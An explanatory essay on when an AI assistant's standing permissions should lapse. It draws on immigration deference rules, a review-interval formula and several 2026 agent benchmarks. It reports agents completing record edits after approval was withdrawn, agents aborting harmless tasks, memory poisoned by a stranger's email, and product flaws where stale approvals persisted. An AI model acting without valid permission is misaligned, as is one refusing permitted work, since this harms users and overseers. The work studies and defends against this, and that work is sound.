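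In this example, which uses invented numbers, waiting a week more than doubles the probability, and the assistant doesn't have to judge her character. Waiting does harm when the need is urgent. Missing the rent is much worse than missing a month of saving, so any sign of an emergency should end the wait.

The revised Spec includes a similar example, in which a user might recognize on reflection that the harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". A model can suggest this but can't choose for the user. In the manager's case, the assistant should hold the next transfer because she has revoked its authority to make it. It should also remind her what she said in January and ask again in a week whether to resume.

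If she asked in January for a week's delay before any withdrawal from her savings, the assistant can hold her to it unless she cancels the delay itself. She can easily cancel it, but having to do so makes her think about the commitment and not just the sofa. A stronger restriction would require the assistant to refuse her direct orders because it had decided that she wasn't herself. The assistant would sometimes be wrong, and she would then have no way to correct it.

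### "Send the weekly figures to Dana"

Most outdated instructions simply have wording that used to be sufficient, and involve no temptation. Suppose that in April a manager told her assistant, "Send the weekly figures to Dana." Dana worked in finance and prepared the sales forecast. In October, Dana leaves to work for one of the company's customers and sends a farewell email with a new address. Priya takes over the forecast, and the next set of figures is due.

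The *literal reading* is ambiguous, because "Dana" could mean the person or the address on file. If it means the person, the figures go to Dana's new address, and a customer learns what everyone else is buying. If it means the address on file, they go to a mailbox that may be closed or that another colleague may now read. The manager never chose between these meanings, because in April the address on file was Dana's.

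On the *purposive reading*, the assistant works out the instruction's purpose and acts on it. If the figures were for the forecast, they should go to Priya. But the manager could have given the same instruction because Dana was checking the numbers for an audit that has finished, or because the manager valued Dana's opinion of them. Priya wouldn't need the figures in either case.

What else the manager said when she gave the instruction matters a lot. If her message in April began "Finance needs these for the forecast", the assistant could reasonably have understood "Dana" to mean whoever does the forecast. An agent's authority depends on the principal's words as the agent reasonably understood them, so sending the figures to Priya would arguably fall within the original scope. Without that context, the assistant would be giving a new person access to sales data based on a guess.

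An instruction's purpose is therefore a much better reason for an agent to stop carrying it out than to redirect it. The assistant can be nearly certain that the manager wouldn't want her figures sent to a customer. That is enough to end its authority to send them there, but it doesn't show that she wants them sent to anyone else.

The assistant can ask in one message: "Dana has left to work for a customer. Should the weekly figures go to Priya, who now does the forecast, or should I stop sending them?" The manager can answer in a few seconds, and the worst likely result is that Priya gets the figures a day late, whereas sending them to a customer can't be undone. Still, some changes in Dana's life hardly matter, and an assistant that asked after every one would be a nuisance.

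| What happened to Dana | Literal reading | Purposive reading | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job, new email address | Send to Dana, at one address or the other | Send to the new address | Confirm the address in the staff directory, send there and mention it |
| Three months' leave | Keep sending to Dana | Send to whoever is covering | Keep sending, and ask whether the substitute needs a copy |
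| Moved to marketing | Keep sending to Dana | Send to Priya | Send once more if marketing may see the figures, and ask |
| Joined a customer | Send to the customer, or to an old mailbox | Send to Priya | Hold the figures and ask |

Different wording in April would have changed some of these answers. "Send the weekly figures to whoever prepares the forecast, currently Dana" lets the assistant switch to Priya without asking, once it has confirmed that Priya has the job. "Send them to Dana until the audit is over" expires when the audit ends. In "Always send them to Dana", "always" probably means every week, not wherever Dana might work. The manager is unlikely to think about this while giving a quick order, so the assistant could ask her then whether the figures are for Dana personally or for whoever does the forecast, and save her answer with the instruction.

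## What should trigger a fresh decision?

Dana's move to a customer is a *trigger*, meaning an event, date or measurement that requires a fresh decision instead of routine renewal. There should be enough triggers to keep the assistant from acting on approvals that no longer make sense, but not so many that the manager stops reading its questions.

The triggers that matter for her assistant are of five kinds:

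- *Elapsed time.* The mailbox access reaches the end of its six months.
- *A changed premise.* The designer who used the design program leaves.
- *A change in the request*, such as a new amount, recipient or dose. The Portuguese course goes from $10 to $14.
- *Signs from use*, such as complaints, disuse or errors. A colleague points out that the weekly report has had the wrong totals for a month.
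- *A change in the agent.* The vendor moves the assistant to a new AI model.

A change in the request is the easiest to detect, because the assistant can compare the new terms with the old ones without knowing why the manager agreed to them. A changed premise is much harder to detect, because the assistant has to know what she relied on when she agreed, and usually nobody wrote that down. Elapsed time is rarely a reason to stop in itself, but it makes it more likely that something has changed without anyone noticing.

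### Which changes are material?

Hundreds of facts about the manager's work will have changed between April and October, and an assistant that asked about each one would be useless. It needs a test of *materiality*, or whether a change could have altered the decision. US immigration officers have had a similar test, on and off, since 2004.

An American employer that wants to hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). To keep the worker beyond the approved period, it files another. The employer, the worker and the job are often the same, so the officer reviewing the second petition has to decide how much weight to give the first approval.

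*The Significance of a Prior CIS Approval of a Nonimmigrant Petition* (Yates, 2004), a US immigration memo, told officers to defer to an earlier approval if the parties and the underlying facts were the same, with three exceptions. A review had found that officers routinely questioned old decisions when nothing material had changed.

A *material error* is a mistake in applying an objective requirement, such as approving a worker whose degree doesn't fit the job. Officers were generally not supposed to reopen judgment calls, such as whether someone's experience was equivalent to a degree. A *substantial change in circumstances* is one that affects whether the employer or worker qualifies. For some visas, moving from specialist work to management counts. *New material information* is a fact the first officer didn't have that would affect eligibility, such as the result of a security check.

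The same distinctions apply to an assistant. The manager's view that her team benefits from the weekly report is a judgment call, and the assistant shouldn't reopen it every few months. If she gave it access to the payroll folder when she meant the sales folder, that is a material error, and the assistant should point it out even if nothing has changed since. Triggers that depend on change may never reveal such an error, which is one reason to keep some scheduled checks.

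Yates also gave no deference to approvals based on a plan. For example, a foreign company opening a US office could get a year to make it operational, and the officer reviewing the renewal had to check that the office was running. The first approval was partly a prediction, and the renewal was the first chance to test it. Similarly, if the manager gave the assistant access to her mailbox in April to see whether it would save her time, the October renewal should start by checking whether it did.

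Officers needed written clearance from a senior official to question a case whose facts had not changed. They also had to state the error, change or new information behind any departure from the old approval. An assistant could easily adopt the second requirement by giving its reason for asking again. It could ask the manager, "Dana has left. Should I still send the figures?" instead of "Please reconfirm this instruction," which she might approve without thinking.

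### How the immigration rule changed

USCIS withdrew the policy in October 2017. Its *Rescission of Guidance Regarding Deference to Prior Determinations of Eligibility* (2017) gives two main reasons. First, the law requires the employer to prove eligibility every time, but deference seemed to require officers to obtain and review the old file to check whether the facts were the same. Second, officers had come to treat deference as a default starting point, and so had probably missed material errors in earlier approvals.

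The first problem is easy to avoid with an agent if someone stores each approval with the facts behind it. The second is harder to avoid. Deference works well when the first reviewer was careful, but an officer who starts by assuming this is unlikely to notice when the reviewer was careless.

USCIS (2021) restored the policy in April of that year. The Department of Homeland Security's *Modernizing H-1B Requirements, Providing Flexibility in the F-1 Program* (2024) made it a regulation, in force from January 17, 2025. The regulation also lets officers withhold deference when the eligibility requirements have changed, a ground that the 2004 memo didn't list. That ground would have covered Rock Island Dam, where the law had added questions that nobody had to ask in 1930.

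A regulation is harder to withdraw than a memo because the government must first publish a proposal and take comments, as the American Immigration Council's *H-1B Modernization Rule Provides Some Comfort But Also Raises Concerns* explains. The department started that process for the deference rule on October 14, 2026, and comments closed on November 13, according to NoticeWatch's *Removing Deference to Prior USCIS Determinations of Eligibility* (2026). Prokerala's *US rule on H-1B extensions would hit Indians hardest* reports that the rule stays in force until a final rule replaces it. Under the proposal, officers could still consider an earlier approval but would no longer have to begin by deferring to it.

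The two sides disagree about what the years without deference show. Shen (2026) wrote *Comment on NPRM Removing Deference to Prior USCIS Determinations of Eligibility* for the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes removing deference. After USCIS withdrew deference in 2017, the denial rate for H-1B workers continuing in employment rose from 5% to 12%, and it was down to 2% in fiscal 2021. Requests for more evidence rose from 21.4% of H-1B cases to about 40%. Shen attributes all of these changes to the deference policy.

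The timing doesn't quite fit, because fiscal 2021 began in October 2020 and more than half of it had passed before deference returned. In its own analysis, the department compared the change in affected petitions with the change in a comparison group. It found no statistically significant difference in denials and a rise of only 2.9 percentage points in requests for evidence. Both sets of figures could be right if officers became stricter with everyone in those years. Shen is right that the department should explain the gap.

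The department's main evidence for the change comes from workplace visits. Inspectors found fraud or other noncompliance at about 22% of the H-1B extension sites they visited in fiscal 2022 to 2025, when the deference policy was in effect, compared with about 17% in fiscal 2018 to 2020, when it was not. But the department concedes that other factors may explain the difference, and a change in how inspectors chose sites could easily explain it.

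Neither side reports how many of the extra denials were correct. A rise in denials from 5% to 12% is an improvement only if most of the additional workers who were denied no longer qualified. To find out, the department could have a second group of officers decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the earlier approval or the first officer's decision.

The department expects the change to affect about 208,000 petitions a year and to produce roughly 6,000 more requests for evidence. It estimates that employers will pay an extra $134,000 a year, or about $22 per request. That seems far too low, since petitions with such requests took an average of 64 days longer. If reviewers leave out delays, they will make reassessment appear to cost almost nothing.

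### How often should someone check?

A scheduled check is a backstop for whatever the other triggers miss. Suppose each check costs $c$, approvals go bad at a rate of $r$ per year, and a bad approval loses $L$ per year until someone stops it. If the checks are $T$ years apart, they cost $c/T$ a year. An approval that goes bad does so, on average, halfway between two checks, so it loses about $LT/2$ before anyone finds out. The average cost per year is therefore about

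$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{rLT}{2}.$$

Waiting longer lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rL}}.$$

Take the Portuguese course at its old price. A question to the manager costs about $5 of her time, there is perhaps a 10% chance each year that she stops wanting the course, and an unwanted course wastes $120 a year. Then

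$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 5}{0.1 \times 120}} \approx 0.91 \text{ years},$$

or about 11 months.

For the mailbox, suppose a proper review takes $60 of staff time, the access has a 5% chance each year of becoming inappropriate, and inappropriate access does $10,000 of damage a year. Then

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 60}{0.05 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.49 \text{ years},$$

or about 6 months, which happens to be the term the manager chose in April. The mailbox review costs twelve times as much as the question about the course, and the access is less likely to go bad, but the possible loss is so much larger that someone should still check it almost twice as often.

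These inputs are guesses, but the interval doesn't have to be exact. If the assistant asked about the course every 22 months instead of every 11, the average cost would rise from about $11 a year to about $14. Asking every month would cost about $60 a year, half the price of the course.

The formula also suggests that the assistant should check the records much more often than it asks the manager. If looking at her usage costs 5 cents, it should look about once a month. If event triggers promptly caught four out of five bad approvals, $r$ would fall to 0.02 for the scheduled check, and the assistant would need to ask about the course only every two years.

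### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that an approval is unlikely to go bad between checks. For the course, the chance is about 9%, so the formula's error is small. But suppose a check costs $500, a bad approval costs $20 a year, and approvals last two years on average. The formula then gives an interval of ten years between checks, although never checking would be cheaper.

It also assumes approvals go bad at a steady rate, but a short steroid course has a known end, so the review belongs on that date. And it assumes every check finds the problem. If a check catches only half the bad approvals, the best interval for the course falls from 11 months to about 6. If the reviewer isn't really looking, checking more often only adds work.

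The formula is most dangerous when the harm is irreversible. $L$ describes a loss that builds up gradually and ends when someone notices. If the assistant sends Dana's new employer the sales figures, all the damage happens at once, and a check the following month undoes none of it. The check has to come just before the action, and it is worth making whenever

$$c < pH,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the approval has gone bad since the last check and $H$ is the harm from one wrong action. Say a leak would cost $5,000 and there is a 0.3% chance that the recipient left in the past week. Then $pH$ is $15, and looking someone up in the staff directory costs the assistant far less than that. Some harms, such as a serious hemorrhage, are also too grave to average in dollars, so fixed dates like Utah's day-90 visit for patients on clot drugs make more sense.

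"Just before" should mean just before the effect, which may come some time after the decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives an example from trading. A system approves an agent's order and queues it, but new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. Each approval records the current version number of the agent's authority, which was 41 when this order was approved. The version is now 42, so a gateway rejects the order, and the agent must get approval again. Likewise, if the assistant schedules an email on Thursday for Friday morning, it should check the recipient again on Friday.

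### When the agent itself changes

The manager gave a particular assistant access to her mailbox. By October, that assistant may have a different model, new tools and six months of memories. Zhang and Zhang treat the model, tools and memories as part of what the user authorized, along with the agent's instructions and any sub-agents. A change to one of these parts matters only if that part can influence a consequential action. If it can, the grant's list of permitted changes determines whether the permission remains valid.

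They sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes, each with a typical response. The table applies these to the mailbox.

| What changes | Example | What happens to the old permission |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The vendor switches to another company's model | Retest the assistant, and continue only if the grant allowed this kind of change |
| Tools | The assistant gains access to the web | Work out what it could now do with the mail, then narrow its access or ask for a new grant |
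| Delegation | It hands some sorting to a sub-agent | Give the sub-agent only what that task needs |
| Phase of the task | It moves from drafting replies to sending them | Continue only if the grant covers sending and any conditions are met |
| Sources it trusts | Text from a stranger's email enters its permanent memory | Trace the text, and review it before any high-impact action |
| Safeguards | The approval step before deletion stops working | Stop until someone outside the agent restores it |

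A sensible grant would let the assistant continue after a routine model update that passes the old tests. The grant should end if switching to another company's model means that a company she never approved will process her mail. Adding a better spelling checker can be harmless, but adding web access gives the assistant a way to send her mail elsewhere, even if its permission to read hasn't changed. A tool's name isn't a reliable guide, because the program behind it can change while the name stays the same.

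Memory is the most difficult of the three because it changes every day. If the assistant remembers that the manager likes short summaries, nobody needs to review the permission she gave. But if it turns a line in a customer's email into a standing rule to copy invoices to a new address, an outsider has in effect given it an instruction. The assistant should then suspend its own access until someone removes the rule, even though its model and list of tools look the same.

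A simpler policy would end the permission whenever any part of the agent changed. It would catch every change to the agent that the system could observe, but would also raise many false alarms. It would still miss the move from drafting to sending, which can happen without any change to the agent. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often their own approach would raise false alarms or miss harmful changes. They propose to measure this by having agents repeat the same tasks after controlled changes.

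The evidence behind a permission can also stop applying when only the agent's surroundings change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent that was evaluated under certain assumptions about the market, which a severe disruption then breaks. The system can lower the agent's limits, require human approval or restrict the agent to recommendations. It can restore the authority later if new evidence supports it, but never beyond what the principal originally allowed. The paper tests this only with a simulated broker, so it shows that the mechanism can work in software but not that it prevents losses in a real market. Likewise, if the manager's company bought a German firm and half her mail arrived in German, a test on English mail would be weak evidence of how well the assistant was sorting her mail.

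### Why good performance shouldn't raise the ceiling

Suppose the assistant has sorted 10,000 messages since April with only a dozen mistakes. That record is a good reason for the system to let it sort without confirmation, if the manager's grant already allowed for this, but not to let it start sending mail.

The record is evidence that the assistant sorts ordinary mail well, but not that it would resist a message written to trick it, since perhaps none arrived. The agent may also have produced the record itself. Zhang and Zhang point out that an attacker who controls the agent could then produce it too, which leaves the ceiling the user set as the only firm protection. An independent audit or a fresh confirmation from the user could justify a tighter guarantee, because the agent can't produce either by itself.

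People earn more responsibility by doing good work, but someone still has to promote them. Similarly, the manager can look at the assistant's record in October and decide to let it send mail. The record should influence her, but the decision is a new grant, and she makes it knowing that she is taking on a new risk.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a fixed ceiling has its own difficulty. If she sets it too low, she will have to keep making new grants, and if she avoids that by setting it too high, it will protect her from very little.

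### What the agent should do after a trigger

A trigger calls for a fresh decision, but the assistant doesn't always have to stop and wait for it. Sometimes the manager's earlier instructions already settle the matter. The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how disruptive an interruption would be.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
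|---|---|---|
| Continue | The change turns out not to be material | The vendor fixes a spelling error in the assistant's menus |
| Continue and tell | The change is within the limits she set, but she might want to know | File storage rises from $15 to $16 a month, and she has allowed up to $20 |
| Extend briefly while asking | A gap would do more harm than a short continuation | Her tablets run out before the doctor can see her, and a pharmacist can supply a few more |
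| Ask first | A mistake would be hard to undo, and waiting does little harm | The weekly report would go to a new outside recipient |
| Stop | The permission has ended, or a safeguard has failed | The assistant finds a stranger's instruction in its memory |

Choosing between a brief extension and asking first is often hard. The earlier formula, $p > a/(a+b)$, still works if $a$ and $b$ cover only the time until someone answers. If the manager usually replies within a day, the assistant should compare one more day under a permission that may be wrong with one day's interruption. A serious doubt about the file storage can therefore be reason enough to ask the manager urgently, but not to miss a payment.

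US work permits show the risks of both allowing extensions and ending them. Until October 2025, people in certain categories who applied on time to renew a permit could keep working for up to 540 days while they waited. According to IANS's *US moves to end H-1B extension 'deference'* (2026), the government ended this because it wanted to vet people before giving them more time. It estimates that 20,000 to 33,000 permits could lapse in an 18-month period starting in May 2027, costing employers $138.1 million in lost productivity, plus $312.1 million from possible staff turnover.

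Ending the extensions makes people who applied on time suffer for the government's delays, though 540 days is a long time to go without a review. A shorter extension with a quick check for obvious problems would have addressed much of the concern about vetting and caused fewer gaps in employment.

An agent's extension should last about as long as an answer normally takes, and it shouldn't repeat automatically, or the authorization will continue by default. The agent also needs authority to grant the extension. When the manager granted the mailbox access in April, she could have included three days' grace for a late reply, but she didn't, so the assistant can't give itself three days now.

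The assistant can, however, use less authority than it has. If a new model makes its sorting doubtful partway through a term, it can suggest folders without moving any messages until she replies. That is often better than stopping altogether, because she loses only the part of the service that is in doubt.

When the assistant has to stop, it should avoid leaving work half done. If it is halfway through moving 400 files when she withdraws its access, the remaining files may be hard to find, and it no longer has permission to finish. It should tell her which files it has moved and ask whether she wants to let it finish the move or put the files back.

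## Do AI agents notice that circumstances have changed?

An assistant can respond to a trigger only if it notices it. To stop paying for the design program, the manager's assistant has to look for relevant changes, find that the designer has left, infer that nobody needs the program any more, and act on that conclusion when the next $40 charge comes up. Researchers tested these abilities in several 2026 studies, and models that did well at one often did badly at another.

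### Looking for a change

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether models with a search tool look for changes that nobody has mentioned. It pairs a direct question with an indirect one for each of many recent events. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive, and the indirect one asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book about programming languages. A model fails the indirect question if it suggests Hoare.

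All the events took place after the models' training data ended, so a model could learn about them only by searching. Phukan and colleagues asked each indirect question three times with search turned off, and kept the question only if the model recommended the dead person every time. If the same model left that person out when it could search, it had very probably learned of the death.

They tested eight models, each on up to 200 deaths and up to 200 departures from public office, with low and high reasoning effort. Six of the models came with their own search tools. These are their scores on the deaths:

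| Model | Direct question, high effort | Indirect question, low effort | Indirect question, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 30% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86% | 32.5% | 34.5% |

At high effort, the median gap between the direct and indirect scores was 27.5 points, and every model except MiMo with its own search tool answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions correctly. Finding the information was therefore rarely the problem.

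To see what went wrong, Phukan and colleagues gave all the models the same search tool and recorded every search. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least 75% of the failures on deaths occurred when the model had made no search that could have revealed the death. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search at all for 68% of these questions. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time. Moving from low to high effort raised the indirect score by an average of 28.1 points and reduced failures from not looking by 28.9 points, so more reasoning helped almost entirely by making the models check.

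The gap was smaller for people who had left office, at a median of 15 points with high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models have learned that officeholders change routinely, so they check. An assistant with the same habit might check a subscription's price every month but never check whether Dana still works in finance. The researchers point out that how often something changes is a poor guide by itself, because death is rare but rules out every recommendation of the person who died. They propose weighing how likely an assumption is to be out of date against how much depends on it. The earlier rule for irreversible actions, $c < pH$, rests on the same reasoning.

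This is strong evidence that models often fail to check whether circumstances have changed, but it can't show how much checking would be too much. Everyone in the test had died or left office, so no model lost points for needless checks. GPT-5.4 made a median of 16 searches per question about deaths to get its high score with the shared tool. That many searches might be fine before sending sales figures to a new address, but would be excessive before every $10 payment.

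### Inferring what a change means

Even when the relevant fact is already in front of it, an assistant may not see what follows from it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they mention having broken a leg playing basketball. The researchers buried both remarks in conversation histories that could be as long as a novel, and then asked three kinds of question:

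- *Is it still true?* "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
- *A request that assumes the old fact.* Someone asks for a bike maintenance plan on the grounds that the user cycles daily.
- *A request that mentions neither remark.* "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

In half of the scenarios, the fact itself changes, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, something else changes and has a knock-on effect on the fact, as with the broken leg. The table gives the score for direct changes first, then the score for knock-on changes.

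| System | Is it still true? | Request assumes the old fact | Request mentions neither | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

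The middle column is the most worrying for renewals, because people who request a renewal usually assume that the old reason still holds. Someone who writes "Please update the card for our design program", for example, assumes that the team needs the program. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified an outdated fact when asked about it, but mostly complied with requests that presupposed the fact was still true. The manager may therefore get a better answer by asking "Does anyone still use the design program?" than by saying "Renew the design program", even though the assistant has the same information both times.

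The scores also limit how much she can conclude from an assistant's silence. Suppose the assistant notices 55% of knock-on changes, as Gemini did when the request mentioned neither remark, and never raises a false alarm. It is then about 2.2 times as likely (1 divided by 0.45) to renew something without comment when nothing has changed as when there has been a knock-on change. At GPT-5.4's 17%, it is only about 1.2 times as likely.

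Some of the scenarios may be too demanding. In one, a user says they have gotten used to the pace of life in Portland, and later complains of relentless dry heat and a scorpion in their boot. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on vacation. Human experts reviewed every scenario, so probably few are this ambiguous. But real evidence often is, and an assistant that isn't sure whether someone has moved should ask.

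Better storage alone doesn't solve the problem. LightMem was the best existing memory system that Chao and colleagues tested. For requests that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but even then 99% of its answers failed. LightMem had kept both memories without identifying which one was current. When new information affected an old entry and LightMem retrieved that entry, it marked the entry for an update only 3.3% of the time.

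Their own prototype, CUPMem, makes that decision when the new information arrives. It looks for older memories that the information might affect, including memories about other subjects, and marks each one as still active, out of date, replaced or uncertain. Later answers can rely only on active memories. In the manager's case, the assistant would mark "the team needs the design program" as uncertain in August, when the designer's farewell email came in, and wouldn't have to connect the email to the program when a payment was due in October.

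CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. It was much less successful with requests that mentioned neither remark, and Gemini did better on those without it. Chao and colleagues designed both CUPMem and the test, so CUPMem could score lower on other tests.

### Following a changed instruction

Sometimes the principal announces the change. If the manager tells the assistant to cancel unused subscriptions under $20 and later lowers the limit to $15, the assistant only has to apply the new limit, not detect the change.

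Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this with 125 tasks with checkable answers, including programming, mathematics, database queries and calls to software tools. In one version, the model got the final task in a single message. In the others, a simulated user arrived at the same task through a conversation, adding some requirements, replacing others and withdrawing a few. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

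The eight models got full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks when given the final task directly, but on only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%, and GPT-5.4 from 61% to 22%.

The conversation's length explains little of the drop in score. In a control conversation with just as many turns, the user gave the whole task at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 in the control, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the conversation with changes.

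In one encouraging exception, a model's score rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705, as the number of changes increased. This was on tasks that required calling software tools, the kind most like the assistant's work. It isn't clear why the score rose. When models failed at these tasks, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place, such as changing the date when the user had changed the amount.

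Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, StateForge, which keeps a separate list of what the user currently wants. After each message, a model updates the list and removes anything the user has withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. If the manager had asked for figures in euros because they were for a German partner, and then said the partner had pulled out, the model would remove both the partner and the euros from the list. The model that answers the user receives the updated list alongside the latest message.

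On conversations with a medium number of changes, StateForge raised one model's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model a perfect list of the current instructions raised the score to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 it scored on conversations with no changes. So even with the right instructions, the model did worse when the old ones were still in the conversation.

StateForge's design may not matter much. Two simpler methods that recapped the conversation, using as many model calls and as much text, were not significantly worse. Ordinary methods of shortening a long conversation helped little or not at all (average scores of 0.354 and 0.392), perhaps because a summary can keep an old value next to its replacement. Another experiment, with live tools, also supports a plain recap. The agent lost about a tenth of a point of partial credit when it had to work out the user's final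 wishes from the conversation, but the loss disappeared when the user restated them at the end. It could therefore help if the manager or the assistant stated the current rule in one sentence before the assistant cancels anything.

An instruction to do something later is harder still, because the agent has to remember it at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the model chose an everyday activity and decided whether any of its deferred tasks had come due. Some tasks depended on the time and others on events, such as an appointment slot opening up. The model could see the clock, email and other sources only if it chose to check them.

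During the week, the user rescheduled six tasks, changed three in other ways and canceled two. Liu and Gabriel tried eight ways of organizing the agent, but the models never carried out more than 47.2% of the updated tasks on time. With the plain version, they carried out 37.5%. In one failure, a task had moved to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. The agent checked the clock and took the medicine but missed the task.

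The method that worked best on updated tasks reminded the agent every 30 simulated minutes to check for news. It also led to 489 wrong actions across the eight models, compared with 199 for the plain version and 134 for a version that kept a to-do list. Frequent reminders made the agents more active but not much better at judging when to act. Even with the reminders, the agents completed only 15.8% of tasks that required checking a source other than the clock.

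The best overall method averaged 65.1% on a score that penalizes both missed and needless actions, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% using that method. Half of the models were much smaller, with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters, and they lower the averages. The test also provides little evidence about revocation, because only two of its 11 updates were cancellations and Liu and Gabriel don't report separately how often agents carried out a canceled task.

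### Acting after permission has changed

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, comes closest to the manager's problem because the change in circumstances affects permission itself. Five models worked through 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting edit to a record. Their instructions allowed the edit only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which the owner gave it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

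In the *silent* version, the agent got no signal. In the *notice* version, the agent got a factual notice with the result of its preparation. In the *status* version, the agent got no notice but could use a tool to check the current position at any time. Each version had 36 runs per model, and the table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task without valid permission.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool available | Runs with a status check after the change |
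|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused the other runs, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

The silent column includes many runs that don't test whether an agent notices a change. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no way to see the change, for example because the owner had withdrawn an approval that none of its tools could look up. If it finished the task, it acted without permission however careful it was. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change with its tools for reading records. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 without permission and Sonnet completed 9, and these counts are a fairer basis for judging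 them.

Sonnet seldom checked whether anything had changed, the same weakness that Phukan and colleagues found in older models. When it received a notice of a change, it never went ahead without permission. When it had to use the status tool to find out, it checked in only a third of the runs and wrongly went ahead in 22 of the 36. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as good at obeying a change it knew about, but it checked nearly every time, so it did almost as well with the status tool as with a notice.

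Qwen's 15 failures in the notice version have a different cause. In 12 of them, it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. Sending several steps at once saves time, but the agent can't learn anything between them.

Agents can also change the circumstances themselves. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, a reviewer approved two edits to version 7 of a support ticket, and all five models sent both edits together. The first edit created version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second under the rules, but the unprotected system applied the second edit every time. Whether that matters depends on the edits. Correcting a spelling shouldn't invalidate approval for a new delivery date, but refunding an order probably should invalidate approval to ship it.

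### Stopping when nothing has changed

An agent that never acts would avoid every unauthorized action, so false alarms matter too. Santos-Grueiro ran a narrower experiment with 54 tasks, in which the model saw the result of a check and had to commit to the action or abort, with no chance to check again. Some versions included a flag marking a required fact as no longer valid, and the rest were harmless controls.

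| Model | Committed despite the flag | Committed when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 harmless tasks, and the only four actions it took were wrong. Qwen went ahead almost every time, so its decision to go ahead has a strength of only 1.04 as evidence that the action is fine, about the same as an approval from a tired user of a coding agent. Fable's decision to go ahead has a strength of about 12.6, though again only for the runs that its provider allowed.

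GPT said it refused because it wanted to check again first, which the experiment didn't allow, so its refusals may not reflect the omission bias that other models show in moral dilemmas. In the main study, where they could check, GPT and Sonnet each completed all 72 runs in which nothing had changed. The false alarms may therefore come mostly from forcing an agent to decide without letting it check. If the manager's assistant can't reach the staff directory on a Friday morning, it might hold the weekly report for no good reason. Giving the assistant a way to check would probably help more than telling it to be bolder.

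### Who else has to notice

Even a model that checks for permission every time can act without it, because the owner may withdraw it just after the last check. Santos-Grueiro therefore wants the service making the change to check the permission as the change takes effect, as the gateway does when it rejects an outdated trading order.

Having the service check permissions also lets a good agent recover. In a test with coding tasks, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system without saying so, but left permission to publish to a test system. GPT, Fable and Sonnet ran 12 of these tasks in total, and none checked the permission before trying to publish. When the service refused, they published to the test system in 11 cases and stopped in the remaining one. Without the service's check, all 12 attempts to publish to the live system succeeded.

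Real products have had the same weakness. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, after a user approved running a script, the agent would still run it even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. The collection can't show how common such flaws are, since 13 of the 17 come from one product.

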